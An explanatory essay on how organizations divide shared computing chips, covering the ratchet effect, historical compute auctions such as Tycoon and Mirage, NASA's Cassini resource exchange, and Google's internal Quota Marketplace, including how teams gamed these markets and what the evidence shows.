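Suppose A's main project slows down for a quarter and needs only 30 of A's 60 chips. If A returns the other 30, B can use 10 and C can use 20, for work worth a total of 140 dollars an hour. If A keeps them, its best use for them is a backlog of minor experiments worth 30 dollars an hour. The organization therefore gains 110 dollars an hour if A returns the chips.

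Now suppose the centre will cut A's quota next quarter by whatever A leaves unused, and there is an even chance that the main project will need all 60 chips again. The cut would then cost A 270 dollars an hour half the time, or 135 on average, so A runs the backlog. Even without a backlog, A would do better to keep the chips busy with worthless work, as users of one search company's machines did by running busy loops.

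The threat also makes it harder to buy the chips back. A would want at least 165 dollars an hour for the 30 chips, or 5.50 a chip, to make up for the lost experiments and the risk to its quota. B and C would get an average of 4.67 dollars' worth of work from each chip. If returning chips had no effect on the quota, A would accept anything over 1 dollar a chip.

The centre does have a reason to look at past use, because A's project may have shrunk for good. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* describes the same dilemma in firms that install new equipment. Nobody knows at first how much the machines can produce, so it makes sense for the firm to adjust the work standard with experience. But workers who expect this have less reason to work hard in the meantime. Studying the job directly can help, though less when workers improve with practice. The centre can similarly profile A's programs to see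 how many chips they need, but this won't show whether the project will be busy next quarter.

An AI agent that works on a single task and has no stake in later ones has no future quota to protect, so it lacks this motive to waste chips. The team that runs the agent still has the motive and may pass it on through the agent's instructions.

### Fixed periods, rewards and other units' results

The 1971 reform fixed each year's targets and rates at the start of a five-year plan. Weitzman thought this made the ratchet much weaker without removing it, because good performance took longer to raise the next target. A centre can likewise promise to leave quotas alone for a year, but the effect depends on how it sets them afterwards. If next year's quota equals this year's average use, A's quiet quarter lowers the average by 7.5 chips. A then goes without 7.5 chips for four quarters, which is the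 same total loss as 30 chips for one quarter, but later. The delay helps if A's manager discounts the future heavily or expects to have another job by then. The temptation to look busy will probably be strongest just before the review, when the delay is shortest.

Units also have to believe the promise. Freixas and colleagues point out that a planner who can commit in advance never does worse, since the planner could commit to whatever they would have done anyway. They suggest several reasons why planners still don't commit. A planner can usually change the rules at will, and a successor may not feel bound by them. New information keeps arriving, and it is hard to write down in advance how the rules will respond to it. Even the Soviet rules contained vague provisions for changing targets in extraordinary situations. A new model can overturn an AI lab's plans in a month, so a centre would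 find it hard to ignore what it learns for a whole year.

Paying units to return chips works faster, because it rewards them at once. The centre can also adapt the Soviet formula to get advance notice. Suppose a returned chip is worth 6 dollars an hour if the unit promised it in advance and 4 if it didn't, and a promised chip that doesn't arrive costs 12 because someone's job has to stop. If the centre sets *b*, *a* and *c* to 6, 4 and 12, A will promise a number of chips that it will fall short of one time in four, which is also the best promise for the organization.

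A reward for returning chips can encourage inflated requests. If a team's quota depends on what it asks for, the team can ask for 90 chips, use 60 and collect payment for the other 30. The centre therefore has to base the quota on something the team doesn't control. It also must not treat returned chips as proof that the team needs fewer.

One such basis is the average use of comparable units. If the centre gives each of ten similar units a quota equal to the group's average use, A lowers its own quota by only three chips when it returns 30. Its expected loss next quarter falls from 135 dollars an hour to 13.50, and it will return its chips for 1.45 dollars each. If the centre leaves A's own use out of the average, that price falls to 1 dollar, the same as it would be without a ratchet.

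Setting a unit's quota from other units' usage works only if the units are alike. A company with a search division, a cloud division and a research lab can't infer one's needs from the others', and a unit with unusual work will get the wrong quota every year. Similar units could also agree to keep all their chips busy, since each unit's wasteful use would raise the others' quotas. A large service with hundreds of research groups is better placed because it can compare groups in the same field, and so many groups would find it hard to coordinate.

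A company with few units can move its managers instead. Charness and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that an employer can weaken the ratchet by committing to transfer people between jobs, when the hidden information is about the job and not the person. A manager who will run a different project next year has little reason to waste compute to protect this one's quota. However, the new manager has to learn what the project needs, and until then may give the centre an honest but wrong forecast.

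## What happened in the first auctions of compute?

An auction divides chips according to what units bid now, so the centre doesn't have to set quotas from past use. Chun, Buonadonna and colleagues (2005), in *Mirage*, trace the idea back to Harvard, where users once bid for time on a shared computer called the PDP-1. According to Sutherland (1968), in *A futures market in computer time*, the price of time there moved with demand, and more important projects could get better access. Use also avoided the swings that were common under monthly schemes. (A user with a monthly allowance has a reason to save it at first and spend whatever is left in the last week.)

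Interest in pricing computer time soon faded. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues explain in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* that the schemes of the 1960s were complicated relative to their benefit. Most shared computers belonged to one organization and had cooperative users, so researchers worked on keeping the machines busy instead.

### Shares in proportion to bids

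In 2004, Lai, Rasmusson and colleagues, in *Tycoon*, described an auction that they had built at HP Labs and run on 22 machines in California and England. They wanted users to be able to start a program and forget about it, without returning to bid. Each user leaves some credits on a machine and says how long they should last, and user *i* then receives the fraction

(*b*ᵢ/*t*ᵢ) / (sum of *b*/*t* over all users)

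of the machine, where *b* is the user's remaining credits and *t* is the number of seconds over which to spend them. The software recalculates the shares every ten seconds. A user who takes up a whole share pays the full *b*/*t* per second, and one who uses half of it pays half.

In one test, two users rendered film frames on the same machines. Both had 10 dollars in credits, but the first spread them over 100,000 seconds and the second over 10,000, so the second bid ten times as much per second and was entitled to ten elevenths of the processor time. The first user's low-priority job had been finishing 1.1 frames a second on its own. When the second user's urgent job started, it finished about 0.9 frames a second and the first job slowed to 0.2. In another test, two users had identical credits, but one ran all the time and the other started after 400 seconds. The user who started later got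 75% of the machine, because the other had already spent most of its credits.

A lone user can get the whole machine for the smallest possible bid. A user with rivals should bid less than the resource is worth to them if unspent credits have any other use, although Lai and colleagues write that such a user should bid the full value. Suppose X and Y share 100 chips, and either could use all of them. Each chip is worth 6 dollars an hour to X and 3 to Y. If both bid their full value, X offers 600 dollars an hour and Y offers 300. X made two thirds of the total bid, so it gets two thirds of the chips and pays 600 dollars an hour for chips worth 400 to it. Both would do better by bidding less. Once X offers 133 dollars an hour and Y offers 67, neither can gain by changing its bid.

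X still gets two thirds of the chips, so the organization gets 500 dollars an hour instead of the 600 it would have got by giving X everything. Proportional shares always leave something for the lower bidder. This works for a web server that can run on a slice of a machine, but not for an experiment that needs 64 machines at once, because Tycoon runs a separate auction on each machine and a user may win a large share of some and little of the rest.

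### Mirage

Intel's research laboratory in Berkeley had 148 sensor nodes, small wireless devices on which researchers tested programs. People signed up for them first come, first served until 9 December 2004, when the laboratory switched to Mirage, an auction that sold nodes in bundles. A user could bid, for example, 99 credits for any 64 nodes for four hours at any time in the next day. Every hour, the software ranked the bids by credits per node-hour and worked down the list, accepting each bid that fitted into the nodes still free over the next 72 hours. Winners paid what they had bid.

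Over the next four months, 11 research projects submitted 322 bids and received 312,148 node-hours. Four of the projects used more than three quarters of those node-hours.

Projects could spend credits only on time on the nodes. Each project started with 1,000 credits, except for two based at the laboratory, which started with 2,000. Mirage divided the payment from each winning bid among all the accounts, giving those two projects double shares, so a project that didn't bid in a busy week earned credits to spend later. If all 18 registered projects had accounts, a winning bid of 1,590 credits would have given each project with a single share about 80.

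Mirage also charged a savings tax, a fixed percentage of each account's credits above its starting amount, and shared out the proceeds in the same way. At a rate of 10%, an account with 1,500 credits and a starting amount of 1,000 would lose 50. An idle account therefore drifted back to its starting amount. Without the tax, projects that seldom used the nodes would have piled up credits while heavy users ran out, even in weeks when nodes stood idle. Chun and colleagues call this "use it or lose it", but it is gentler than cutting the quota of a unit that leaves chips unused, because a project never loses its starting amount. A project with a surplus still has some reason to spend it on minor experiments before it is taxed.

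Bids in Mirage ranged from 0.0003 to 3.43 credits per node-hour, a factor of about 10,000. Its designers took this as evidence that the value of the nodes varied enormously, which is the main argument for an auction over equal shares. The range probably overstates the variation, since some users bid next to nothing because nobody else was bidding. Price movements are better evidence, as prices rose exponentially in the days before conference deadlines, when researchers needed the nodes most.

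### How users beat the rules

The designers knew that users could sometimes do better by bidding dishonestly in their auction, and they wanted to see what people would do. *Addressing Strategic Behavior in a Deployed Microeconomic Resource Allocator* (Ng, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2005) describes four strategies.

At first, everyone could see the outstanding bids, so some users underbid. One user often bid 1 or 2 credits when there was no competition. Low bids did no harm by themselves, because the laboratory had no use for the revenue. But if a rival appeared before the hour was up, the low bidder had to raise the bid. In theory, repeated rebidding gives the nodes to whoever values them most. But people bid once and perhaps changed their bid once, so the auction sometimes closed with bids that were too low, and the nodes could go to someone who valued them less.

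*Shortened requests* did more damage. Before one conference deadline, users had booked all 148 nodes for the full 72 hours, and only one new hour came on sale each hour. A user who wanted 32 hours in a row had to wait for 32 new hours to accumulate. A 16-hour bid could win after only 16 hours, however low it was, and the longer request then had to start waiting again. Other users could respond by requesting even fewer hours, and winning requests shrank to two hours, too short for some experiments.

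The operators replaced the auction on 29 March 2005. They hid the outstanding bids, which greatly reduced underbidding and rebidding. They also extended the period on sale to 104 hours while still requiring jobs to start within the first 72. The extra 32 hours matched the longest request that Mirage allowed, so when a free hour first became available as a starting time, the period on sale already extended far enough for a job of any length. Short and long requests could therefore compete for that hour from the start, and the one with the higher bid per node-hour won.

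Within about a week, a user had found a way to win by *splitting a bid*. Near the deadline, nearly everyone wanted all 97 nodes of the larger type, and Mirage still published past winning bids, so the user could tell. On 2 April, these bids competed:

| Project | Credits offered | Nodes | Hours | Credits per node-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U2 | 1,590 | 97 | 32 | 0.51 |
| U1 | 130 | 40 | 4 | 0.81 |
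| U1 | 5 | 24 | 4 | 0.05 |
| U1 | 1 | 33 | 4 | 0.01 |

U1 bid 130 credits for 40 nodes, and U2 bid 1,590 credits for 97. The software ranked bids by credits per node-hour, which put U1's bid first. That left 57 nodes, too few for U2's request, and U1 got them for another 6 credits because nobody else wanted them. If U1 had honestly bid the same 136 credits for all 97 nodes at once, its bid would have come to 0.35 credits per node-hour and ranked below U2's.

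The operators hadn't yet closed this loophole when they wrote about it. They considered allowing each user only one bid at a time, or ranking a user's overlapping bids from the lowest upwards. They also planned to use better software to search for the most valuable combination of bids. That would have made splitting bids less profitable, but users could still sometimes have gained by misstating what the compute was worth to them. VCG would remove that incentive, but computing its exact allocation and payments could take too long. A fee for each revised bid was meant to discourage users from starting with low bids.

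A rule that makes honest bidding the best strategy in a single auction can fail to do so when the auction repeats. Suppose a user could win nodes now for 50 credits or tonight for 10. The user does better to wait, and the nodes may go to less valuable work in the meantime. Ng and colleagues suggest charging each winner the lowest price they would have paid at any time before their deadline. Users then have no reason to wait, as long as they can't claim a later deadline than their real one.

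Chun and colleagues report that the same person first bid 1 credit when there was no competition, then discovered the advantage of short requests, and then found the split bid. One determined user among Mirage's 11 projects was enough to spoil the auction just before a deadline, when it mattered most who got the nodes, but this doesn't show that most users cheat.

### Why markets had not caught on

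Several of Mirage's designers also worked on the paper by Shneidman and colleagues, which is optimistic about markets but lists obstacles that a better auction rule would not remove. An organization that uses a market has to say what it wants from its machines, such as the greatest total value or protection for small experiments. People who have never had to make that choice may find the argument uncomfortable.

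The seller then has to decide what to sell. Memory is useless without some processor time. A program that runs short of memory starts using the disk heavily, so a buyer can affect resources it never bid for. Buyers also have to predict their needs before the auction and put a value on them, but few people could say what four hours of processor time is worth a week before a conference.

Credits cause their own problems. Heavy users run out, people who hoard credits or leave take them out of circulation, and each newcomer's starting balance adds to the supply and can push up prices. Shneidman and colleagues suggested using real money instead. They expected researchers to object to losing machine time to richer groups, but noted that research grants can already have that effect. They also warned that people may tolerate a crude system to avoid a confusing form. Confusion seems to have been less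 of a problem at Berkeley, where users found Mirage's web page easy enough, although some asked for a fixed price at which they could get nodes at once instead of waiting for the auction.

### Google's auctions

Google could avoid some of these difficulties because it owned the machines and decided how much each team could spend. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2025; first published in 2009) describes an experimental market in which engineering teams bought and sold long-term quotas of processors, memory and disk. Each resource had its own price in each cluster. A team listed the bundles it would accept, such as the same machines in either of two clusters, and the most it would pay for any of them. Teams could also offer to sell quota they already held.

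The market used a *clock auction*, which starts from a reserve price for each resource and raises prices in steps. At each step, software acting for each team picks the cheapest bundle on its list at current prices, or drops out if even that costs more than the team's limit. The auctioneer adds up the requests and raises the price of every resource for which demand exceeds supply, with larger increases for larger shortages, up to a maximum. This repeats until no resource is oversubscribed. All winners then pay the same price for a given resource in a given cluster.

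With about 100 bidders and 100 resources, this took a few minutes. Stokely and colleagues rejected VCG because it would have been too slow and charged teams different prices for the same thing. But the clock auction doesn't search for the most valuable division, so it can miss it. Suppose A, B and C bid for the centre's 100 chips, and each wants its full request or nothing. C drops out when the price passes 4 dollars an hour per chip, but A and B still want 110 chips in total. When the price passes 6, B drops out too. A gets 60 chips, 40 stay unsold, and the organization gets 540 dollars of value an hour, although serving A and C would have produced 700. If B had asked for 40 chips, the auction would have stopped just above 4 dollars with every chip in use. With many small bidders, less would go unsold.

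Google set each reserve price by multiplying the resource's cost by a weight that rose with the cluster's use. The weight was above 1 in crowded clusters and at most 1 in lightly used ones. It rose more steeply as a cluster filled up, because Google wanted teams to leave clusters that were 99% full but didn't care whether they moved from a 40% full cluster to a 15% full one.

Google ran six auctions over several months. Most successful bids were for space in underused clusters, and most of the quota that teams sold was in crowded ones. Some large teams sold their quota where prices were highest and moved to other clusters. Others paid far more to stay, presumably because rebuilding their software for another cluster would have cost even more, and a central office would have struggled to identify which teams were in that position.

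For the last three auctions, Stokely and colleagues compared the limit each winning team set with the price it paid or received.

| Auction | Median difference | Average difference | Trades that went through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92% | 6.14% | 58.9% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 20.78% | 88.2% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 2.02% | 50.0% |

They attribute the falling median to teams' growing familiarity with market prices. The average fluctuated partly because some sellers named very low prices, trusting competition among buyers to produce a fair one. But a limit within a tenth of a percent of the final price was probably a guess at that price, which the trading website updated while bidding was open, rather than what the resource was worth to the team. If so, Google learned little from the bids about the value of the work, and some teams may have lost quota they needed because they guessed slightly too low.

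Teams also learned to profit from price differences between one auction and the next. In an ordinary market, such arbitrage is useful because it brings prices closer together. Inside a company, it can also give a team a bigger budget even though its work has not become more valuable, and quota held for resale may sit idle. Google responded by redesigning its internal budgeting to discourage hoarding and overestimating.

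Stokely and colleagues report significant improvements in overall utilization, but they only compare the clusters before and after the auctions, with no control group that kept the old system. Even if the new prices caused teams to move, the auction itself may not have been the reason, because Google had already made crowded clusters more expensive through its reserve prices. A published price list with the same weights might have led many of the same teams to move.

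### Trading mass and power on a spacecraft

In the 1990s, NASA tried using an internal market to divide limited mass, electrical power, data capacity and money among the instrument teams on Cassini, a spacecraft bound for Saturn. A project manager would normally have kept a reserve for teams that ran short. Hanson, who managed the market while a doctoral student, explained in *Re: JPL: Cassini Mission Status* (1999) that such reserves go to whichever teams look most desperate at the end, so teams have little reason to manage well. Matson, the mission's project scientist, adds in *Cassini Free Market Resource Allocation* (2010) that teams learn to hide whatever they haven't used and to declare themselves bankrupt early, before the reserve is gone.

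Cassini's managers instead gave the whole reserve, about 15%, to the instrument teams at the start and let them trade. Teams could also trade money, so a team could lend this year's surplus and earn interest. Software and a broker helped arrange deals among several teams. For example, one team could give mass to a second, which paid a third, which gave power to the first. Three senior managers could veto a trade, but no team could appeal against a trade afterwards. Any instrument that arrived on time and within its limits was guaranteed a place on the spacecraft.

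Wessen and Porter (2013), in *Bidding Your Way to the Launch Pad*, report that the instruments' final costs were within 1% of the initial estimates and that their total mass was 7% below the 12 teams' first proposals. By comparison, *On Coming In Under Budget and On Performance* gives an average overrun of about 74% for 26 sets of NASA science instruments. *Optimization of Space System Development Resources* cites eight missions from the 1980s that exceeded their cost allocations by an average of 121% and their mass allocations by 24%.

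The gap is large, but trading was only one of the differences between Cassini and those missions. The teams faced a hard budget because the managers had no reserve left and could do little to rescue them. They also had a reason to stay within that budget, since they were promised a flight if they did. Either of these could have kept costs down without trading. If the initial estimates already included the 15% reserve, that would also explain some of the gap, but far from all of it. Much of the published praise comes from people who worked on the exchange or the mission.

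Ledyard, Porter and Rangel (1994) also found that an exchange's results depended on its rules. In *Using computerized exchange systems to solve an allocation problem in project management*, they tested possible designs in the laboratory and then recommended that managers choose the rules carefully.

An exchange also requires the centre to decide what each team starts with. A team that exaggerates its needs and gets ten extra kilograms can sell them, so trading may increase the reward for exaggerating. Cassini's managers negotiated a contract with each team and had experts review it before trading opened. For auctions that use credits, Wessen and Porter suggest dividing the credits equally or according to past budgets or allocations. They admit that no method is perfect, but prefer one argument about credits at the start to many arguments about resources later.

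## How does Google's market for training chips work?

Google runs an internal market called Quota Marketplace that clears about once a minute. In 2009, Stokely and colleagues described only occasional auctions of long-term quota there. The computing association USENIX (2026) lists the paper about Quota Marketplace in the programme of its July conference on operating systems. Sivan and colleagues report that the market has several thousand daily users and manages a double-digit percentage of Google's machine-learning chips. It handles only training jobs, which can survive interruptions.

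### Weights, credits and bids

Company administrators give each business unit a *market weight*, which sets its total purchasing power. The unit's administrators then issue credits to its teams as a steady income. If a unit has a weight of *W* and issues *C* credits an hour, each credit is worth *W*/*C* in the market's standard currency.

Suppose teams A and B belong to a business unit called North, which has a weight of 400, and C is the only team in South, which has a weight of 200.

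| Team | Credits issued to it per hour | Value of one credit in standard credits | Income per hour in standard credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (North) | 600 | 0.40 | 240 |
| B (North) | 400 | 0.40 | 160 |
| C (South) | 200 | 1.00 | 200 |

An engineer submits a training job to the team's queue in the usual way. An automated bidder works down the queue, estimates what each job would cost, and adds up a bid for each type of chip, within the team's credits and settings. Users can set a maximum price for a job and see current and past prices on a dashboard, but most keep the default settings. The bidder can revise its bids in every cycle, whereas Mirage's users seldom revised theirs.

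### Finding the price

At a given price, each team gets the smaller of two amounts: the chips its jobs need, and its bid divided by the price. The market searches for the lowest price at which these amounts fit within the supply. If everyone's jobs fit at a price of zero, the chips are free. (Business units that own chips pay a blended price, but the example leaves this out.)

The three teams again share 100 chips, and can use 60, 50 and 40 when they are busy.

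| Situation | Price (standard credits an hour) | A's chips | B's chips | C's chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three are busy and bid their income | 6 | 40 | 26.7 | 33.3 |
| A needs only 28 chips | 5 | 28 | 32 | 40 |
| A is busy again and bids 440, using savings | 8 | 55 | 20 | 25 |

In the second row, A spends 140 standard credits an hour and saves 100. After four hours of this, it has saved 400 and can outbid the others for a while. B and C get more chips while A spends less, and A can get more later when it needs them, without anyone asking an administrator.

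Team A gains nothing by inflating its request when its credits limit what it can get. If it claims to need 90 chips in the first row, it still gets 40. A team with spare credits can get extra chips by exaggerating, but it spends credits on every chip its jobs occupy.

However, the market doesn't measure what the work is worth to the organization. If A's chips are worth 9 dollars an hour each, B's 6 and C's 4, as before, the division in the first row produces 653 dollars an hour, while the best possible division produces 780. C gets a third of the chips because South has a third of the total weight. When every team is short, the result is the same as a quota in proportion to credits. The market improves on such quotas by letting teams choose when to spend their credits and on which type of chip.

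The market also treats all chips of one type as a single worldwide supply, because separate markets for each location would have had few bidders and unstable prices. In about 10% of cases, a team wins chips but finds none free where its job has to run. In about 1%, enough chips are free but they don't form the connected block that the job needs. Google accepted some failed placements to keep the market simple. Mirage was designed to sell exact bundles, which made it easier to exploit.

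### Who loses when a team gets more credits

Teams still have a reason to exaggerate when they ask administrators for credits. Sivan and colleagues say these negotiations have become relatively rare mid-quarter, and easier when they happen. An administrator can give a team more credits without deciding which other team should lose chips.

Another team still loses the chips that B gains. If North issues another 250 credits an hour to B, it issues 1,250 in total, and each is worth only 0.32 standard credits. A's income falls from 240 standard credits to 192, which buys 32 chips instead of 40, and A's savings also lose a fifth of their value. C's income doesn't change.

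An administrator who gives in to every appeal therefore harms only teams in the same business unit. This is better than a shared currency, in which one lenient administrator could dilute everybody's credits. But within the business unit, a generous grant still appears harmless to the administrator who makes it, and the team that loses chips as a result may not know why. Sivan and colleagues write that everyone at Google agrees on the goal of maximizing value to the company, and that managers can settle disputes about what is valuable from the top down. People who share that goal can still believe that their own project serves it best, so the company still has to judge their claims.

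### Limits on bids

A team that has saved for months could flood the market with credits, so Google limits bids in two ways. One limit caps a team's bids at a multiple of its income, and Google calls that multiple the team's *income leverage*. With a leverage of 1.5, A could bid at most 360 standard credits an hour. Sivan and colleagues describe leverage as a setting that teams can adjust, so it protects the other teams only if Google also restricts how high a team may set it. But a tight limit makes savings less useful, which gives a team with plenty of credits a reason to spend them now on minor experiments.

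A team must also be able to afford its bid for the next 120 minutes. If future income counts towards this, A can bid its income plus half its savings, or 240 + 200 = 440, as in the last row of the table. It has to lower this bid as its savings run down. The software adds income and deducts charges only every five minutes, but the market clears more often. Without this limit, a team could bid far beyond its means until the next deduction, and prices would jump each time the software updated the accounts.

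Business units, but not teams, also pay real dollars for their purchasing power. The head of North could spend that money on staff or equipment instead, and so has a reason not to ask for too large a weight. Sivan and colleagues don't give the rate, so it is hard to tell how strong that reason is. A team leader can't trade credits for staff or equipment, but the market doesn't need team leaders to value credits as money. *Large Market Games with Near Optimal Efficiency* (2015) notes that people in large organizations often try to spend their whole budget, because they get nothing for what is left. A leader who does this still wants each credit to buy as much useful computing as possible.

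### Fuller machines

Sivan and colleagues compared two pools, each with hundreds of thousands of chips of the same popular type. One pool used the market and the other conventional quotas. Some chips in each pool ran *opportunistic* jobs, which use whatever capacity the jobs with priority leave free.

| Average share of chips | Market pool | Conventional pool |
|---|---|---|
| In use | 93% | 75% |
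| Running opportunistic jobs | 5.67% | 33.5% |
| Running jobs with priority | about 87% | about 42% |

The gap is large, but Google did not assign teams or jobs to the two pools at random. The market suits exploratory work with flexible deadlines, which can use idle chips that other work can't. Sivan and colleagues also built the system they were measuring. The priority figures are partly a matter of definition, because a job in the market pool has priority when its team has won chips with credits. The figures show that teams wanted the chips enough to spend credits on them, but not that the teams' work was worth more.

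An occupied chip may also be getting little done. Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025), who studied Google's own chips in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, warn that a chip counts as occupied even while its job waits for data or repeats work lost in an interruption. They prefer to measure efficiency by multiplying three fractions: how often a job has all the chips it needs, how much of that time it makes progress, and how close its program comes to the hardware's top speed. This matters here because Sivan and colleagues acknowledge that the market interrupts jobs somewhat more often than fixed quotas do. But jobs in the market pool would have to get about a fifth less done per occupied hour to cancel the market's advantage, which seems a large drop for somewhat more frequent interruptions to cause.

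A new chip type allows a closer comparison, because both pools received it over the same ten weeks. In the market pool, use rose almost as fast as supply, while in the conventional pool it lagged well behind. Teams had to adapt their software to the new chips, and many heard about them from colleagues by chat or email. Teams were evidently looking for bargains, since the price started very low and rose exponentially until it had almost reached that of a comparable older chip. Some of the delay in the conventional pool may have arisen because administrators had to assign the new chips before anyone could use them.

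The market also used chips that Google would otherwise have held back. Some were a reserve for sudden increases in customer traffic, and others had arrived before the business unit that ordered them was due to start paying. Their owners could lend them because the market can return them within minutes. Over another ten weeks, these loans always added at least about 25% to the market's capacity.

Fast reallocation explains much of that gain, and it doesn't require prices. A scheduler that applied max-min fairness across all business units every minute could also have lent out reserves and filled idle chips. Google compared its market with quotas that administrators seldom revise, so the measurements don't show how much the prices contributed.

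### Why a chip-hour should not always cost the same

Sivan and colleagues argue for prices on theoretical grounds instead. They compare the market with *chip-hour rules*, which entitle each team to some amount of computing and let it choose when to use it. One such rule is Karma, which tracks the chips that teams lend and borrow. A Karma credit always buys the same amount of computing, however scarce chips are that day.

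Suppose teams X and Y share two chips for two rounds, and each team can use both chips in both rounds. A chip is worth 10 dollars to X in round 1 and 4 in round 2, and the reverse to Y. Their requests look identical, so a chip-hour rule gives each team one chip per round, for 14 dollars of value per team. If each team instead has two market credits, X spends both in round 1 and Y spends both in round 2. Each team then gets two chips in the round when it values them at 10 dollars each, for 20 dollars of value per team.

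Teams could try to fix this by hiding their less urgent needs, but that can leave chips idle. Suppose X values a chip at 4 dollars in round 1 and 10 in round 2, while Y needs chips only in round 2. Under Karma, if X takes both chips in round 1, Y has priority for both in round 2, and X ends up with 8 dollars' worth of work. If X asks for nothing in round 1, it gets one chip in round 2, worth 10 dollars, so it does better by leaving two usable chips idle. In the market, the early chips would cost 0.57 credits each and the late ones 1.43. X would buy both early chips and 0.6 of a late one, Y would buy the other 1.4, and each team would get 14 dollars' worth of work. Sivan and colleagues prove that every chip-hour rule is Pareto inefficient in some case like these, whether or not teams are honest.

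Chip-hour rules can also be unfair over time, even when every chip is worth the same. Suppose three teams have equal rights to three chips over three rounds. One team can use all three chips in round 1 and none afterwards, while the other two can use all three in every round. Each team's fair share is equivalent to using three chips for one round. A chip-hour rule doesn't have information about later demand, so it gives the first team one chip in round 1, and that team gets nothing more. With *n* teams, the first could end up with only 1/*n* of its fair share. In the market, each team gets three credits. The first team spends all of its credits in round 1 and the others save theirs for later rounds, so each team gets its fair share.

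To prove that the market is Pareto efficient, suppose some other division of the chips made one team better off and no team worse off. At the market's prices, the better-off team's new chips must cost more than its budget, or it would have bought them already. Every other team's new chips must cost at least as much as the ones it bought, or it could have bought them and had credits left for more. The new division would therefore cost more in total than the old one. But both contain the same chips at the same prices, so their totals must be equal, and no such division can exist.

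This is efficiency only in the weak sense, because the theorem holds even when the company gives C's work too much weight and the organization loses as a result.

### What the teams have to know

The proofs assume that teams are *price-takers*, meaning that none of them can move prices by changing its own bids, but X and Y can. If Y bids only in round 2, X could win both chips in round 1 with a few hundredths of a credit and use the rest to compete with Y in round 2. Y could do the same to X if X bid only in round 1. They reach an equilibrium when each spends 1.43 credits in its good round and 0.57 in the other, and each gets about 16.6 dollars' worth of work. That is better than the 14 under the chip-hour rule, but worse than the 20 they would get as price-takers.

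More competition can remove the problem. With two teams like X and two like Y bidding for four chips a round, nobody gains by holding credits back, and each team gets 20 dollars' worth again. Economists have studied such games as *Fisher markets*, in which buyers can't use their budgets for anything else. *Nash equilibria in Fisher market* (2010) describes a small market in which a buyer gains by misstating its preferences. *Large Market Games with Near Optimal Efficiency* proves that the resulting loss shrinks towards zero as the market grows. According to *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (2016), fairly small constants limit what one buyer can gain in a Fisher market, but the gains can be unlimited when participants also bring goods to sell.

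Google's market probably has enough teams for the assumption to be reasonable most of the time. It is less safe when one team wants a large share of a scarce chip type for a giant training run.

Teams also have to forecast their own needs and future prices. In the example with three rounds, the two steady teams waited because they expected later chips to be cheaper. If they had spent one credit in each round, the team with the early need would have paid 1.67 credits a chip in round 1 and bought 1.8 chips, or 60% of its fair share. That is more than the one chip it gets under a chip-hour rule, but well short of the three in the theorem. Google publishes several months of past prices, which helps with regular patterns but not with the launch of a new model.

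How fair the market is to a team depends on when the team buys. If a team pays *f* times the average price over the long run, it gets at least 1/*f* of its fair share of chips. A team that works only before conference deadlines, when chips cost twice the average, could get as little as half. Sivan and colleagues observed that average prices didn't vary much between teams, though they give no figures. Teams with the same deadlines seem likely to be an exception, since Mirage's prices rose exponentially before deadlines. Whether that is unfair is debatable, because many other teams want chips at the same time.

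### Guarantees that don't depend on the other teams

Other researchers have asked how much value a team can guarantee itself however its rivals behave. In their model, one shared resource goes to one team each round, and each team's value for a round is drawn at random from a distribution that stays the same over time. The ideal result for a team entitled to a third of the rounds is to get exactly the third it values most.

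Lin, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Online Resource Sharing*, studied an auction with credits in which the highest bidder wins each round and pays its bid. They proved that a team can always secure about 59% of its ideal result. To do this, the team starts with one credit for each round in its fair share, bids only in its most valuable third of rounds, and picks each bid at random between 0 and 2.41 credits. If it always bid the same amount, rivals could narrowly outbid it, and it could be sure of only half its ideal result. No rule can guarantee every team more than about 63%. *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction* (2026) finds that in an auction of this kind, strategic bidding reduces the teams' combined benefit by at most a factor of 1.283 in the long run.

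Chip-hour rules do better on this test than the earlier theorems might suggest. Lin and colleagues report that dynamic max-min fairness, which gives priority to whoever has received least so far, also guarantees half of the ideal result. Zahedi and Freeman point out that this rule is Karma with no guaranteed share in each round. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Allocation via Dynamic Max-min Fairness* (2023) adds that users get close to the best result under mild assumptions about their values. These guarantees assume that needs keep recurring, so they don't contradict Sivan and colleagues' example, in which a team has all its needs in the first round. A chip-hour rule might be good enough for an organization whose teams have recurring but unpredictable needs, and it would be easier to explain.

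### Saving credits before they gain value

Sivan and colleagues describe two ways to cheat Google's market. The first exploits the exchange rate between a business unit's credits and the standard currency. North issues 1,000 credits an hour, each worth 0.40 standard credits. Suppose A saves 1,000 of them, worth 400 standard credits, and North then issues only 100 an hour. North's weight is still 400, so each of its credits is now worth 4. A's savings are now worth 4,000, ten times as much as before, although nobody has given North more purchasing power.

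One remedy is to record the exchange rate at which each credit was issued. A's old credits would then keep their old value, but A would hold credits worth different amounts. Another is to shrink every balance when the exchange rate rises, so that A's 1,000 credits become 100. Sivan and colleagues expect this to cause many complaints, because teams would lose credits after a decision they had no part in. They leave the choice open and treat it as a problem of designing a system that users can understand.

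A firm limit on leverage would help in the meantime. A's income is still worth 240 standard credits an hour after the change, since it receives a tenth as many credits at ten times the value. If its leverage is 2, it can bid no more than 480, whereas the 120-minute rule alone would allow a first bid of 2,240. At 480, A would take about 17 hours to use up its windfall and couldn't take over the market at once. The trick also requires the business unit's administrators to cut the income rate, so a team can't do it alone.

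### Bidding for jobs that never run

The other trick works because teams bid for queued jobs but pay only for jobs that run. A team could submit a job that needs every chip of one type in one location, and set it to fail immediately if it starts. The job would raise the price for everyone else at no cost to the team.

Suppose a fourth team, D, has an income of 200 standard credits an hour and bids all of it on such a job while A, B and C are busy. Bids now total 800, so the price rises from 6 to 8. The market assigns D 25 chips, too few to start its job. A, B and C drop to 30, 20 and 25 chips and pay a third more per chip. D pays nothing and can place the same bid in the next cycle. Opportunistic jobs may use D's 25 chips, but the chips then go to whoever happens to be waiting.

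Google could charge for the chips that a team wins rather than those it uses. D would then pay 200 standard credits an hour for its trick. But honest teams would also pay for failed placements, when the market assigned them chips in the wrong place. Google has recently moved the choice of location into the market software, so these charges should become fairer as placement improves.

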